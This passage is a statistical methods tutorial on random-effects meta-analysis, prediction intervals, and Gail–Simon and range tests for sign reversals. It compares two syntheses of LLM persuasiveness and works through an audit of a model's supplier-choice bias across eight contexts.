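### Two syntheses of the same question

Researchers have used these methods to study whether language models persuade people better than humans do. A positive effect means that the model was more persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined experiments that compared the two directly. Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, gave almost the same question to a system of AI agents that searches for papers, extracts the numbers and runs the meta-analysis. A run took about half an hour and cost about $1.50. Maier and Feuerriegel worked on both syntheses.

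Both use Hedges' g, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes, with a correction for small samples. The values of τ below are rough calculations from the published intervals and I², and they assume that all effects within a synthesis are equally precise.

| | 2025 synthesis | 2026 automated synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 7 | 8 |
| Effects | 12 | 20 |
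| Mean g | 0.02 | 0.143 |
| 95% interval for the mean | −0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |
| I² | 76% | 88% |
| τ (approximate) | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| τ divided by the mean | about 5 | about 1.3 |

The automated synthesis has the higher I² and τ, but its mean is larger relative to τ. That larger ratio gives more support to a positive sign in most contexts, although I² alone would suggest that its effects are less consistent.

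Taherinezhad and colleagues describe the two means as broadly similar because they differ by 0.12, within a tolerance of 0.20. That tolerance is too wide for judging whether the means have the same sign, since +0.09 and −0.09 would also fall within it. A reader of the 2025 synthesis would conclude that no average advantage has been established for either side, while a reader of the 2026 synthesis would conclude that language models are more persuasive.

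Much of the difference comes from which studies each synthesis included. The two syntheses share five studies. The 2025 synthesis included two more, one that the agents' search missed and one whose full text they couldn't retrieve. One of these two, a study of political chatbots, supplied 8,411 of the 17,422 participants in the 2025 synthesis. The agents added three studies, including one about people's preferences for AI-written messages, which the lead author of the 2025 synthesis judged irrelevant. The automated search also had a broader question, which allowed comparisons with any control message not written by a language model, including neutral texts, which are easier to outperform than a human trying to persuade.

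Even where the studies overlap, the extracted effects agree only moderately (a correlation of 0.69 across seven matched pairs), so selection doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

The twenty effects are also far from independent. Ten of them come from just four groups of participants, because the agents recorded two or three outcomes for each group. Another six come from two papers by Bai with nearly identical titles and the same three sets of policy outcomes. These papers appear to be two versions of one study, so there may be only eleven separate samples in total. Taherinezhad and colleagues describe an ordinary random-effects model, without a level for shared samples, so their interval is probably too narrow.

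It is also unclear what explains the variation. Hölbling and colleagues tested three possible moderators, features of a study that might change the effect: the language model, the topic, and whether people read one message or held a conversation. None was significant alone. Together they accounted for 82% of the variance between studies, but this combined analysis estimated six coefficients from twelve effects, and the researchers warn that it may overfit. The moderators also overlap heavily. All the GPT-3 experiments used single messages, and all the Claude experiments used conversations. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health.

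In that combined model, language models did worse on politics than on health, by 0.22. The automated synthesis found the reverse, with a mean of 0.18 for politics and −0.02 for health. But six of its seven political effects come from the two Bai papers, and six of its eight health effects come from one paper on vaccination messages, so the gap between topics could easily be due to other differences between those papers.

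## Which sign should be expected in an untested context?

Suppose the company wants to use its model in a ninth context, a tool that suggests suppliers to small shops, where nobody has measured the tendency. The eight tested contexts can still support a forecast, as long as the forecast allows for how much the true effects vary between contexts.

### From the mean to a new context

The confidence interval for the mean, −0.5 to 3.0, describes the average over contexts. A single context can lie far from that average, so the interval can't serve as the forecast. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a prediction interval, which is meant to contain the true effect in a new context drawn from the same distribution.

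1. As in the random-effects model, the true effect in the new context, θ, follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ².
2. The estimated mean, μ̂, has a normal distribution around μ with variance SE², the square of its standard error.
3. The new context played no part in the estimate, so the two deviations are independent and their variances add up. The difference θ − μ̂ has mean zero and variance τ² + SE².

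If we knew τ, the 95% interval would be μ̂ ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²). We only have an estimate, so Higgins and colleagues replace 1.96 with the larger critical value of a t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom:

μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE²)

For the eight contexts, t is 2.45 and √(5.2 + 0.78) is also about 2.45, so the interval is 1.25 ± 6.0, or about −4.7 to 7.2.

The k − 2 is a convention. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls it an ad hoc modification. Some statisticians use k − 1 instead, which gives an interval of −4.5 to 7.0 here.

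Adding contexts reduces the uncertainty about the mean but not the variation between contexts. With 80 contexts and the same mean and τ, the confidence interval would shrink to [0.7, 1.8], but the prediction interval only to [−3.3, 5.8].

Higgins and colleagues illustrate this with two datasets. The first contains eight real trials of human albumin for critically ill patients, with no detectable heterogeneity. The second contains 80 imaginary studies that they constructed to have the same estimated mean and standard error, but with effects scattered widely in both directions. A report that gave only the mean and its confidence interval would be identical for both, although a doctor would draw very different conclusions from the two datasets.

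The prediction interval refers to the true effect. An auditor who checks the forecast with 2,500 choices in the shop tool will get an estimate with its own sampling error, so the range for that estimate is wider, about −5.2 to 7.7.

### The share of contexts with each sign

An interval from −4.7 to 7.2 contains both signs but doesn't make them equally likely. The same-sign share is often more useful. Under the normal model, the positive share is

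Φ(μ̂ / τ̂) = Φ(1.25 / 2.28) ≈ 71%

where Φ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. A forecast for one new context should also allow for the uncertainty in the mean and in τ. With the t-distribution from the prediction interval, the chance of a positive effect in the shop tool is 69%.

Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele proposed a way to estimate the share without reading it off a normal curve. Padgett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Analytic methodology for childhood predictor analyses for wave 1*, use it to summarise survey results from 22 countries. The auditor first moves each estimate yᵢ toward the mean to obtain a calibrated estimate:

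ỹᵢ = μ̂ + √(τ̂² / (τ̂² + sᵢ²)) × (yᵢ − μ̂)

The positive share is then the number of calibrated estimates above zero, divided by k. In the supplier audit, the square root is 0.92, so +4 becomes +3.8, +1 stays at about +1.0, −2 becomes −1.7 and −3 becomes −2.6. Six of the eight calibrated estimates are positive, so the positive share is 75%.

The adjustment removes the spread due to sampling error, so it matters most when there are few trials. With 100 choices per context and the same mean and τ, 71% of the true effects would still be positive, but only about 59% of the estimates would be. Counting the signs of the raw estimates would then make the tendency look less consistent than it is.

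The square root gives the calibrated estimates a variance of τ². Without it, this is the usual shrinkage formula, which is better for estimating the effect in a single context but pulls the estimates too close together as a set.

The two shares differ because the normal model uses only the mean and τ, while the calibrated estimates keep the pattern of the data. None of the eight calibrated estimates lies between −1.7 and +1.0, but the normal model puts about 20% of the true effects between −1.7 and zero. The difference is much larger when we use the band of ±1 point around zero.

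| True effect | Normal model | Calibrated estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Above +1 | 54% | 75% |
| Between −1 and +1 | 29% | 0% |
| Below −1 | 16% | 25% |

Each context accounts for 12.5 percentage points in the calibrated column. Conversation 6 has a calibrated estimate of +1.02, so a tiny change would move it into the band and reduce the first figure to 62.5%.

With eight contexts, neither method is precise. The t-based confidence interval for the mean runs from −0.8 to 3.3. Even with τ known exactly, the normal model would give a positive share of 36% if the mean were at the lower end and 93% if it were at the upper end. Perfect measurements would not help much, because six positive effects in eight independent draws are compatible with any share from about 35% to 97%. The difference between 71% and 75% is negligible by comparison. An auditor can report that the effect is probably positive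 in a majority of contexts, but not much more.

### How often prediction intervals include the opposite sign

A statistically significant average often has a prediction interval that includes zero. *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016) reports on 479 medical meta-analyses from the Cochrane Library that had a statistically significant mean and some estimated heterogeneity. In 347 of them (72.4%), the 95% prediction interval included no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. In 97 (20.3%), it included an opposite effect as large as the mean.

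A 95% prediction interval includes zero whenever the estimated chance of an opposite effect exceeds 2.5%, so these figures don't mean that 72% of the treatments harm somebody. In the worked example by IntHout and colleagues, seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps had a mean effect of −0.51 standard deviations, where negative values mean fewer symptoms, with a confidence interval from −0.96 to −0.07. The prediction interval ran from −1.60 to 0.58, but the estimated chance that steroids would do nothing or make symptoms worse in a new setting was only 14.7%. Reporting that chance is more informative than reporting that the interval crosses zero.

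Many of the intervals were also wide because Cochrane meta-analyses tend to contain few studies. With four studies, the formula IntHout and colleagues used has a multiplier of 3.18 instead of 1.96.

Yang and colleagues calculated prediction intervals for the 512 meta-analyses in ecology and evolution for which they had compared τ with the mean. They separated the variation between studies from the variation among effects within a study, and based the intervals only on the variation between studies. The mean was significant in 321 of the meta-analyses, and the interval excluded zero in 71 of those 321 (22%). The estimated probability that a new study would exceed a "meaningful" threshold rose from 64% to 71% when they left out the variation within studies. They conclude that findings in their field generalise more often than ecologists believe.

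That conclusion is relative to a very low starting point, since 78% of the significant results still had an interval that included zero, slightly more than in the Cochrane reviews. The threshold is also questionable, because Yang and colleagues used the lower confidence limit of each meta-analysis, which can be close to zero. When they used a conventional "small effect" of 0.2 standard deviations instead, the probability was 51%, even after they removed the variation within studies.

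The separation is still useful for an audit because the right interval depends on how the company will use the model. Suppose half of the supplier τ² came from differences between prompt templates within a context. A forecast of the average effect over many templates should leave that half out. The interval would then narrow to about −3.3 to 5.8, if the standard error of the mean stayed the same. But if the shop tool will run on a single template, its effect includes that template's deviation, and the company needs the full interval.

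### Coverage with few contexts

A 95% prediction interval should contain the new true effect in 95% of audits. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, tested this on simulated meta-analyses with known true effects. With 3 to 25 studies of very unequal precision, the standard interval contained the new effect only about 90% of the time. They attribute the shortfall to the t-distribution, which accounts only roughly for uncertainty about τ. When the studies were equally precise and heterogeneity was high, with an average I² of 91%, the interval contained the new effect almost 95% of the time with as few as five studies.

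The supplier audit is close to this favourable case, with eight equally precise estimates and an I² of 84%. But the 95% coverage is only an average over many audits, and individual intervals can differ greatly from it. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Matrai, Koi and colleagues, 2024) shows that with few studies, many intervals cover almost the entire distribution of true effects while a few cover very little of it. In its simulations with seven studies and an I² of about 71%, half of the standard intervals covered at least 98% of the true effects, yet the average coverage was only 80% to 90%.

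Matrai and colleagues conclude that a prediction interval from a small number of studies can't support a reliable conclusion, and they advise against reporting one for fewer than 15 studies. Other statisticians set the minimum at three to five. An auditor with eight contexts should at least print the eight estimates beside the interval, so that readers can see how few estimates it is based on.

As a remedy, Nagashima and colleagues propose a parametric bootstrap, which simulates possible new effects instead of relying on a single estimate of τ. Each round has three steps.

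1. Draw a value of τ² from the range of values compatible with the observed Q.
2. Recalculate the mean with this τ² and add a random error to represent the uncertainty about the mean.
3. Add a random deviation with variance τ² to obtain a possible effect in a new context.

After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the simulated effects form the prediction interval. Its average coverage stayed close to 95% in nearly all the simulations that tested it, even with three studies. For the supplier audit, each end of the interval moves by only about 0.1 points.

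In three published data sets, the bootstrap intervals were 11% to 31% wider than the standard ones. In one of these sets, 22 trials of antidepressants for fibromyalgia pain, the standard interval ran from −0.84 to −0.02 and the bootstrap interval from −0.89 to 0.02. The two intervals are almost identical, but only the bootstrap interval includes zero, so a reader who checked only for zero would draw opposite conclusions from them.

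Another weakness of the standard interval is that it always extends equally far on both sides of the mean, even when most effects cluster on one side and a few lie far away on the other. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Edgington's Method for Random-Effects Meta-Analysis Part II*, construct predictive distributions that can be lopsided. For each possible value of the mean, Edgington's method adds up the studies' one-sided p-values. Each p-value lies between 0 and 1, so an extreme estimate has limited influence on the sum. In the supplier audit, this method's central estimate of the mean is about 1.5 instead of 1.25, because the two negative estimates pull it down less.

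Kronthaler and Held also allow for uncertainty about τ. In their simulations with more than three studies, their intervals had close to 95% coverage, much like the bootstrap intervals, and did clearly better than the standard interval when heterogeneity was moderate.

The estimated chance of a given sign can depend heavily on the method. Kronthaler and Held reanalysed seven trials of corticosteroids for patients in hospital with COVID-19. The estimated chance that the drugs would not reduce deaths in a new setting was 9% with the standard method, 13% with the bootstrap and 26% with the full version of their own method. With only seven trials, the between-trial variance τ² was estimated very imprecisely, at 0.03 with a confidence interval from 0 to 2.13. When τ is this uncertain, an auditor should report the range of estimates from several methods.

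### Opposite effects that no study observed

In 148 of the 347 Cochrane meta-analyses whose prediction interval included zero, no study had an estimate in the opposite direction to the pooled effect. The intervals in those 148 allowed for opposite effects because of the spread of results on one side of zero.

Replicability-Index's *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False*, a blog post from July 2026, argues that such opposite-sign effects may be artefacts of assuming a normal distribution. Its main example is a meta-analysis of terror management, the theory that thoughts of death change people's attitudes and behaviour. The 95% prediction interval ran from −1.05 to 1.77. A normal distribution with that interval puts about 30% of the true effects below zero, the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. But negative estimates were rare in the published studies, and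 none were large. The post argues that either researchers left such results unpublished, or the opposite effects don't exist and the 30% figure comes from the assumed shape of the distribution.

We can test this argument on the supplier audit. Under the normal model, we should expect about 2.5 of the eight estimates to be negative, and two are. Both are at least two standard errors below zero, so the negative effects aren't an artifact of the model. But the model's interval reaches −4.7, which is below the lowest estimate of −3.

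Now suppose the two screenings had come out at +8 and +9 instead of −2 and −3. Every estimate would be positive, and the mean would rise to 4. But the two unusually large positive effects would widen the normal distribution in both directions, so the prediction interval would run from −3.2 to 11.2, and the model would put about 7% of the true effects below zero. All eight calibrated estimates would be above +1, giving a positive share of 100%. Here the objection would be correct, because only the assumption of symmetry, and nothing in the data, would suggest a negative effect.

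The answer of 100% may still be wrong. If 20% of true effects were negative, a set of four accurately measured contexts would contain no negative effects 41% of the time, and a set of eight 17% of the time. Finding no opposite results in a small Cochrane review is therefore weak evidence against the normal model. The terror management literature is much larger, so the near-absence of negative estimates there needs an explanation.

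An auditor can at least rule out one of the two explanations. Publication bias makes it hard to know whether psychologists obtained negative results and didn't publish them, but a company that keeps the results from every context it has tested knows whether any were negative. It can then report the normal share and the calibrated share together. If only the normal model gives a substantial share of opposite effects, the company should also state that no tested context showed one.

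Without any assumption about the distribution's shape, the range is too wide to be useful. Higgins and colleagues note that Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at least 95% of any distribution lies within 4.47 standard deviations of its mean. For the suppliers, that range is −9.0 to 11.5, even if we treat the mean and τ as known.

### When the new context resembles the tested ones

Every forecast so far depends on the assumption that the new context comes from the same distribution as the tested ones. Statisticians call the underlying judgement exchangeability, which means that before seeing the results, the auditor expects the effects to differ but has no reason to expect a larger effect in any particular context than in another.

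This judgement doesn't require the auditor to have picked the contexts at random. Higgins and colleagues say that assuming random sampling is a common misinterpretation, since researchers design each study in the light of earlier ones. They prefer exchangeability because it doesn't require them to imagine a population from which the studies were sampled. But the auditor has to defend the judgement, and the formula for the interval won't reveal a mistake in it.

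If the auditor had tested only the six conversations, the mean would be 2.5 and the estimated τ about 0.3, giving a prediction interval from 1.0 to 4.0. The auditor would confidently forecast a positive effect in the next context. If that context were bulk screening, the forecast would probably have the wrong sign. The calculation would be correct for another conversation, but the six conversations contain no information about how the model behaves in screening.

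The 71% estimate from all eight contexts is a poor forecast for either conversations or screenings once we know that the two differ. A new conversation is very likely to have a positive effect, while the evidence suggests a negative effect for a new screening. The estimate is appropriate only if we don't know which kind of use comes next and expect the same mix as in the audit, three conversations for every screening. If half of all new uses were screenings, the positive share would be closer to 50%. Bootstrap and Edgington-based intervals don't solve this, because they also assume that effects follow a normal distribution, which has a single peak.

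Higgins and colleagues say that exchangeability is inappropriate when the analyst believes a known feature matters. The effects may still be exchangeable among contexts that share the feature, so the auditor can make a separate forecast for each kind of use. The company would first have to decide whether the shop tool works more like a conversation or a bulk screening. If it resembles a conversation, the six earlier results support a forecast of 1.0 to 4.0. If it resembles a screening, there are only two results. The standard formula would then need a t-distribution with zero degrees of freedom, which doesn't exist, so the best available forecast is a negative sign with no defensible interval.

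Some new uses will resemble neither kind. IntHout and colleagues warn that when a doctor's patients are very different from everyone studied so far, even the prediction interval can't show what to expect. If the company lets the model negotiate prices with suppliers on its own, the eight results likewise give no sound basis for forecasting the sign, and the company would have to measure it.

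## When do opposite estimates show a real reversal?

Six of the eight supplier estimates are positive and two are negative. The model may really lean toward lesser-known suppliers in bulk screening, or both negative estimates may be sign errors. To choose between these explanations, the auditor needs to know how often chance alone would produce such a pattern.

### Opposite signs by chance

Suppose the true effect is +0.5 points in two contexts, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. An estimate is negative if its random error is below −0.5, which has a probability of Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.31. Either of the two estimates can be the negative one, so the chance of opposite signs is

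2 × 0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 43%

Looking only at significant estimates reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it lies beyond ±1.96. If the true effect is +0.5, the estimate lands above +1.96 with probability 1 − Φ(1.46) ≈ 7.2% and below −1.96 with probability Φ(−2.46) ≈ 0.7%, so 0.7 / (7.2 + 0.7) ≈ 9% of significant estimates have the wrong sign.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this a Type S (sign) error. Yang, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues (2023), in *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude (Type M)*, describe it as the probability of a significant result in the wrong direction. Read literally, that would be the 0.7%, but Gelman and Carlin's rate is the 9%, because they count only significant results. A Type M (magnitude) error is the factor by which an estimate exaggerates the true effect. In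 this example, every significant estimate is at least 1.96 in size, nearly four times the true effect.

Both risks fall quickly as the true effect grows.

| True effect in both contexts (standard errors) | Chance of opposite estimates | Wrong signs among significant estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 48% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 9% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 4% | under 0.01% |

Opposite signs are much stronger evidence of a real reversal when both estimates are statistically significant. If the true effect is +0.5 in both contexts, only 2 × 7.2% × 0.7% ≈ 0.1% of audits produce two significant estimates with opposite signs.

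In medical trials, a subgroup can also appear to be harmed by a treatment that helps all patients equally. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* (Tanniou, van der Tweel and colleagues, 2016) calculates how often this happens in trials with a significant overall benefit. At least one subgroup appears to be harmed in about 12% of trials with six subgroups and 27% of trials with fifteen, but a statistically significant harm appears in fewer than 1% of trials, even with fifteen subgroups.

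### Significant in one context but not in another

Conversation 5 has an estimate of +2 (p = 0.046) and conversation 6 an estimate of +1 (p = 0.32). The difference is 1 point, with a standard error of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 (p = 0.48), so these results don't show that the model has the tendency in only one of the conversations. If the true effect were +2 in both, each estimate would have a 52% chance of being significant, and exactly one would be significant in half of all audits.

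Simon and Altman (1994), in *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology*, warn cancer researchers about this mistake and ask them to test the difference directly. Many trials omit this test. Tanniou and colleagues cite a survey of cardiovascular trials in which 14 of the 21 claims of a subgroup effect relied on separate tests within subgroups.

The usual test of the difference is an interaction test, such as Cochran's Q. Its null hypothesis is that all the true effects are equal, so it detects differences in size as well as in sign.

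In a heart failure trial described by Tanniou and colleagues, the death rate on the drug metoprolol was 0.55 times the rate on placebo outside the United States, but 1.05 times among American patients. The two ratios differ significantly (interaction test, p = 0.003), which is evidence that the drug's benefit differed between the two groups. However, the interval for the American ratio runs from 0.71 to 1.56, so there is hardly any evidence of a reversal, in which the drug increased deaths among Americans.

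### The Gail–Simon test

In 1985, the statisticians Gail and Simon published a test specifically for reversals. *The FREQ Procedure*, part of the manual for the statistics program SAS, gives the formulas. The test has four steps.

1. Divide each estimate by its standard error to get a z-score, and square it.
2. Add up the squares for the positive estimates and, separately, for the negative ones.
3. Take the smaller of the two sums.
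4. Compare it with a critical value that depends on the number of contexts.

For the suppliers, the positive estimates give 16 + 9 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 43 and the negative ones 4 + 9 = 13. The smaller sum, 13, exceeds the 5% critical value for eight contexts, which is about 9.29. The p-value is about 0.011, so the test supports a reversal.

The test uses the smaller sum because a reversal requires good evidence on both sides of zero. Its null hypothesis is that the true effects are either all at least zero or all at most zero (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996, *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*). This includes eight equal effects, as well as an effect of +20 in one context and zero in the other seven. The critical value must keep the false alarm rate at or below 5% in every case the null hypothesis covers.

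The hardest case is one enormous positive effect and seven effects of exactly zero. The positive sum is then certain to be large, so the result depends on the negative sum alone. Each of the seven remaining estimates has a 50% chance of being negative. If h of them are negative, their squared z-scores add up to a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom. Averaging over h gives the p-value for k contexts and a smaller sum of Q:

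p = Σ C(k − 1, h) / 2ᵏ⁻¹ × P(χ²ₕ > Q), for h = 1 to k − 1

Here C(k − 1, h) is the number of ways to choose h contexts from k − 1. For the supplier audit, k is 8 and Q is 13.

| Negative estimates among the seven (h) | Probability of h | Chance that their sum exceeds 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 16.4% | 0.15% |
| 3 | 27.3% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 27.3% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 2.3% |
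| 6 | 5.5% | 4.3% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 7.2% |

Multiplying the last two columns row by row and adding the results gives 1.1%.

Outside this hardest case, the test is very conservative. If the model had no tendency in any of the eight contexts, the test would find a reversal in only about 0.2% of audits. With two contexts, the critical value is 2.71, so the estimates must be on opposite sides of zero and each at least 1.65 standard errors away from it. In the example with two true effects of +0.5, the estimates have opposite signs 43% of the time but meet this condition only 0.4% of the time.

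The supplier result depends heavily on screening 2. Without it, the negative sum falls to 4 and the p-value rises to 0.27. Dropping screening 1 instead gives a p-value of 0.04.

*Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon* (Held, 2024) provides a short program that needs only the estimates and their standard errors. Its example is a trial that compared two treatments in four groups of patients. The differences in the share of patients free of disease after three years were +16.3, −11.4, −4.7 and −15.1 percentage points. The smaller sum is 4.3, which gives a p-value of 0.09. Boos and colleagues also list the results as logarithms of relative hazards, which compare how quickly the disease returned. The signs are the same on this measure, but the smaller sum is 6.5 and the p-value is 0.03. As White and Elbourne pointed out, changing the measure can't remove a true reversal. But it can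 change how strong the evidence looks, so the auditor should choose the measure before seeing the results.

The SAS manual's explanation of its one-sided tests contradicts its formulas. According to the text, a small p-value for the statistic "Q−" indicates negative differences, but the formula computes it from the positive ones. This doesn't affect the test for a reversal, which uses whichever sum is smaller.

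### The range test and later variants

Piantadosi and Gail's range test (1993) uses only the largest and smallest z-scores. It reports a reversal if the largest is above a critical value C and the smallest is below −C. In the same hardest case, the seven estimates with no true effect all stay above −C with probability Φ(C)⁷, and setting this to 95% gives C ≈ 2.44. The suppliers' largest and smallest z-scores are +4 and −3, so this test also supports a reversal (p ≈ 0.009).

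The two tests can disagree. If the only negative estimate were −2.5, the range test would report a reversal, but the Gail–Simon sum of 6.25 would be too small. Three negative estimates of −2 would give a sum of 12, enough for Gail–Simon to report a reversal, but the range test would not report one because none of the estimates reaches −2.44. Boos and colleagues simulated six patterns of reversal and found that the two tests' detection rates differed by at most 6 percentage points. *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) found that the range test loses more power when some groups are much smaller than others.

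An auditor can also do the range test graphically by drawing an interval of ±2.44 standard errors around each estimate and checking whether at least one interval lies entirely above zero and at least one entirely below. *Qualval* (Yu, Suh and Pan, 2014) describes software that offers an interval-based graphical method alongside the Gail–Simon test.

Bayman and colleagues review several later variants. Li and Chan extended the range test to use all the estimates instead of only the two extremes. Silvapulle made the Gail–Simon test less sensitive to outliers and derived exact critical values for small samples. Russek-Cohen and Simon adapted it to two correlated estimates, which an auditor would get by using the same base texts in two contexts. The "pushback" test of Ciminera and colleagues has a higher risk of false positives. In one simulation by Boos and colleagues with no reversal, it detected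 one 31% of the time.

Bayman and colleagues propose a Bayesian test that starts with a prior probability of a reversal and measures how much the data change it. In their simulations, it often detected reversals better than the older tests, especially with unequal group sizes. But it produced many false alarms when true effects were close to zero. With positive effects in two of seven centres and no effect in the other five, it falsely detected a reversal in up to 61% of simulated trials, compared with 2% to 3% for the Gail–Simon test.

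One proposed remedy is to choose critical values that give a 5% error rate on average over the prior distribution. Many effects in that distribution are large and rarely produce estimates of the wrong sign. In an example with three centres, the Gail–Simon sum then had to exceed only 0.0000002, so almost any estimate on the other side of zero would count as a reversal. This calibration would be unsafe for auditing a language model, whose tendencies may be only a few points or less and so more likely to produce estimates of the wrong sign.

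### Why the tests miss real reversals

Boos and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the Gail–Simon test's power, its chance of detecting a true reversal. Their example is a trial with ten centres, large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect. In two centres the true effect is as large as the average but has the opposite sign, and in the other eight it is 1.5 times the average. The test's power is at most 35%, because only a fifth of the patients provide evidence of the opposite effect. If only one centre has the opposite effect, the limit is 22%.

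Tanniou and colleagues describe both the Gail–Simon and range tests as biased and not very powerful. In one of their simulated patterns, an ordinary interaction test was significant 77% of the time, but the Gail–Simon test detected the reversal only 4% of the time, which is below the 5% false-alarm rate it allows. Statisticians call a test biased if it can detect a real effect less often than its allowed false-alarm rate.

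If the true effects in the supplier audit were +2.5 in the six conversations and −2.5 in the two screenings, the Gail–Simon test would detect the reversal about 74% of the time. With −1 in both screenings, it would do so only about 8% of the time. Collecting 10,000 choices per context instead of 2,500 would raise that 8% to about 48%. Rubin, Lagas and colleagues (2020) note in *Sex differences in cancer mechanisms* that no simple formula gives the sample size for these tests, so researchers have to find it by simulation.

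Adding contexts can make a reversal harder to detect. Suppose the auditor tests twelve more conversations and finds a positive effect in all of them. The negative sum is still 13, but the test now allows for nineteen contexts with no true effect instead of seven, so the p-value rises from 0.011 to 0.21 even though the evidence about the two screenings hasn't changed. To learn more about a suspected reversal, the auditor should run the extra trials on screenings.

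Because of this low power, Boos and colleagues suggest measuring the variation instead. Their "interaction magnitude" is the ratio τ/|μ|. They treat variation as important if the lower confidence limit of the ratio is above a cutoff such as 0.5, and in their simulations this detected important variation more often than the reversal tests did. But meeting this criterion doesn't show a reversal, because a treatment that helps half the groups and does nothing for the rest can also meet it.

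They also seem to have left out a square root in their worked example. For the trial with four groups, they report ratios of 0.41 on the first scale and 1.93 on the second, and suggest that the variation is not serious on the first. Their formula gives about 3.3 and 3.9, both far above 0.5.

### Contexts chosen after seeing the results

An auditor might measure eight contexts, pick the highest and lowest estimates, and test them as if they were the only two. To show a reversal, those estimates then have to lie only 1.65 standard errors from zero, on opposite sides. In the hardest case, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30% instead of 5%. With 40 contexts, the chance is 86%. The range test's higher critical value corrects for this selection, but only if the auditor counts every context tested, including those left out of the report.

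Choosing the boundary between groups has a similar effect. An auditor might compare short and long supplier lists and set the cutoff wherever the difference looks clearest. Simon and Altman cite a study of medical markers with no real predictive value, in which picking the best cutoff produced a false positive close to 40% of the time. They advise researchers to name subgroups and cutoffs in advance and to report every analysis.

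The American comparison in the heart failure trial was also made after the fact. The drug's US label says nobody knows whether the weaker results among American patients reflect a true difference or chance.

An auditor can usually run more prompts to check a reversal. If the auditor singled out conversation 1 and screening 2 only after seeing the first audit's results, they can measure both again with fresh base texts and apply the two-context test to the new data alone. The new sample should be large enough to detect a smaller effect than the first estimate, because choosing contexts for their striking results tends to favour exaggerated estimates. If the true effect in screening 2 is −2 instead of −3, 2,500 new choices give a 64% chance that its estimate will be far enough below zero for the test, and 10,000 give a 99% chance.

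### Reversals too small to matter

The auditor can also build the band around zero, fixed in advance, into the test for a reversal. The test is then whether one effect lies above a margin +m and another below −m. The R function *bzGailSimon* (2023) lets users specify such a margin as a meaningful difference.

One way to test for a reversal beyond a margin is to measure each estimate's distance from the nearer edge of the band around zero, counting estimates inside the band as zero. The hardest case is one very large effect on one side and seven effects exactly at the opposite edge, so the critical value is still 9.29. With a margin of 1 point, the positive sum falls from 43 to 9 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 19, and the negative sum falls from 13 to 1 + 4 = 5. The p-value is 0.24, so the audit supports a reversal around zero but not one beyond ±1 point. The test remains significant up to a margin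 of about 0.4 points.

Bayman and colleagues apply the same idea to a trial of cooling patients during brain surgery. Among men, 69% of cooled patients had a good outcome, compared with 57% of the others. Among women, the shares were 64% and 66%. An ordinary interaction test was significant (p = 0.03), but neither reversal test was (p > 0.2). Their Bayesian analysis raised the probability of a reversal from 16% before the data to 64% after. When they counted only effects of at least 10 percentage points in each direction, that probability fell to practically zero. The remaining probability was split about equally between cooling making no meaningful difference for either sex and cooling helping only the men.

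### When no test finds a reversal

Boos and colleagues warn that researchers who find a significant interaction but no reversal may wrongly dismiss the variation as unimportant. In the supplier example with true effects of −1 in both screenings, an auditor who reasoned this way would miss the reversal in about 92% of audits. A non-significant Gail–Simon or range test therefore doesn't show that the contexts share a sign. Showing that requires a test whose null hypothesis is that the sign is opposite in some context.

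## What would show that the sign holds in every context?

To conclude that a model favours the better-known supplier in all eight contexts, the auditor has to reject the null hypothesis that the true effect is zero or negative in at least one of them. An audit with too few trials will usually fail to do so. The tests for a reversal took the shared sign as the null hypothesis, so too few trials left it unrejected.

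The most direct method is to run a one-sided test in each context. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this high if the true value were zero, so it falls below 0.05 when the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. The auditor claims that the sign is positive everywhere only if the p-value is below 0.05 in every context.

This procedure needs no correction for the number of tests. Suppose the claim is false because the true effect in screening 1 is zero. The auditor can then make the claim only if screening 1 passes, which happens at most 5% of the time, regardless of the results in the other seven contexts.

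The supplier audit does not show that the sign holds in every context, because two of the estimates are negative. It does not show this even for the six conversations alone, because conversation 6 has a one-sided p-value of 0.16. The auditor could not fairly leave out conversation 6, since that would be choosing contexts by their results.

An auditor needs many choices per context to show that the sign holds in all of them. If the true effect were +2.5 in all eight contexts, 2,500 choices per context would give each one an 80% chance of passing, but all eight would pass in only 17% of audits. With 10,000 choices per context, all eight would pass more than 99% of the time. If the true effect were only +1 in every context, the auditor would need about 32,000 choices per context for an 80% chance that all eight pass.

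The auditor can use the band of ±1 point around zero to test a weaker claim, that no context has a meaningful effect in the other direction. This means testing each estimate against −1 instead of 0. All six conversations pass, and the largest p-value is 0.023, for conversation 6, whose estimate is two standard errors above −1. The auditor can then say that the model doesn't favour the lesser-known supplier by more than a point in any of the six, though not that it favours the better-known one in each. The two screenings still fail, since both estimates are below −1.

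### At least how many contexts?

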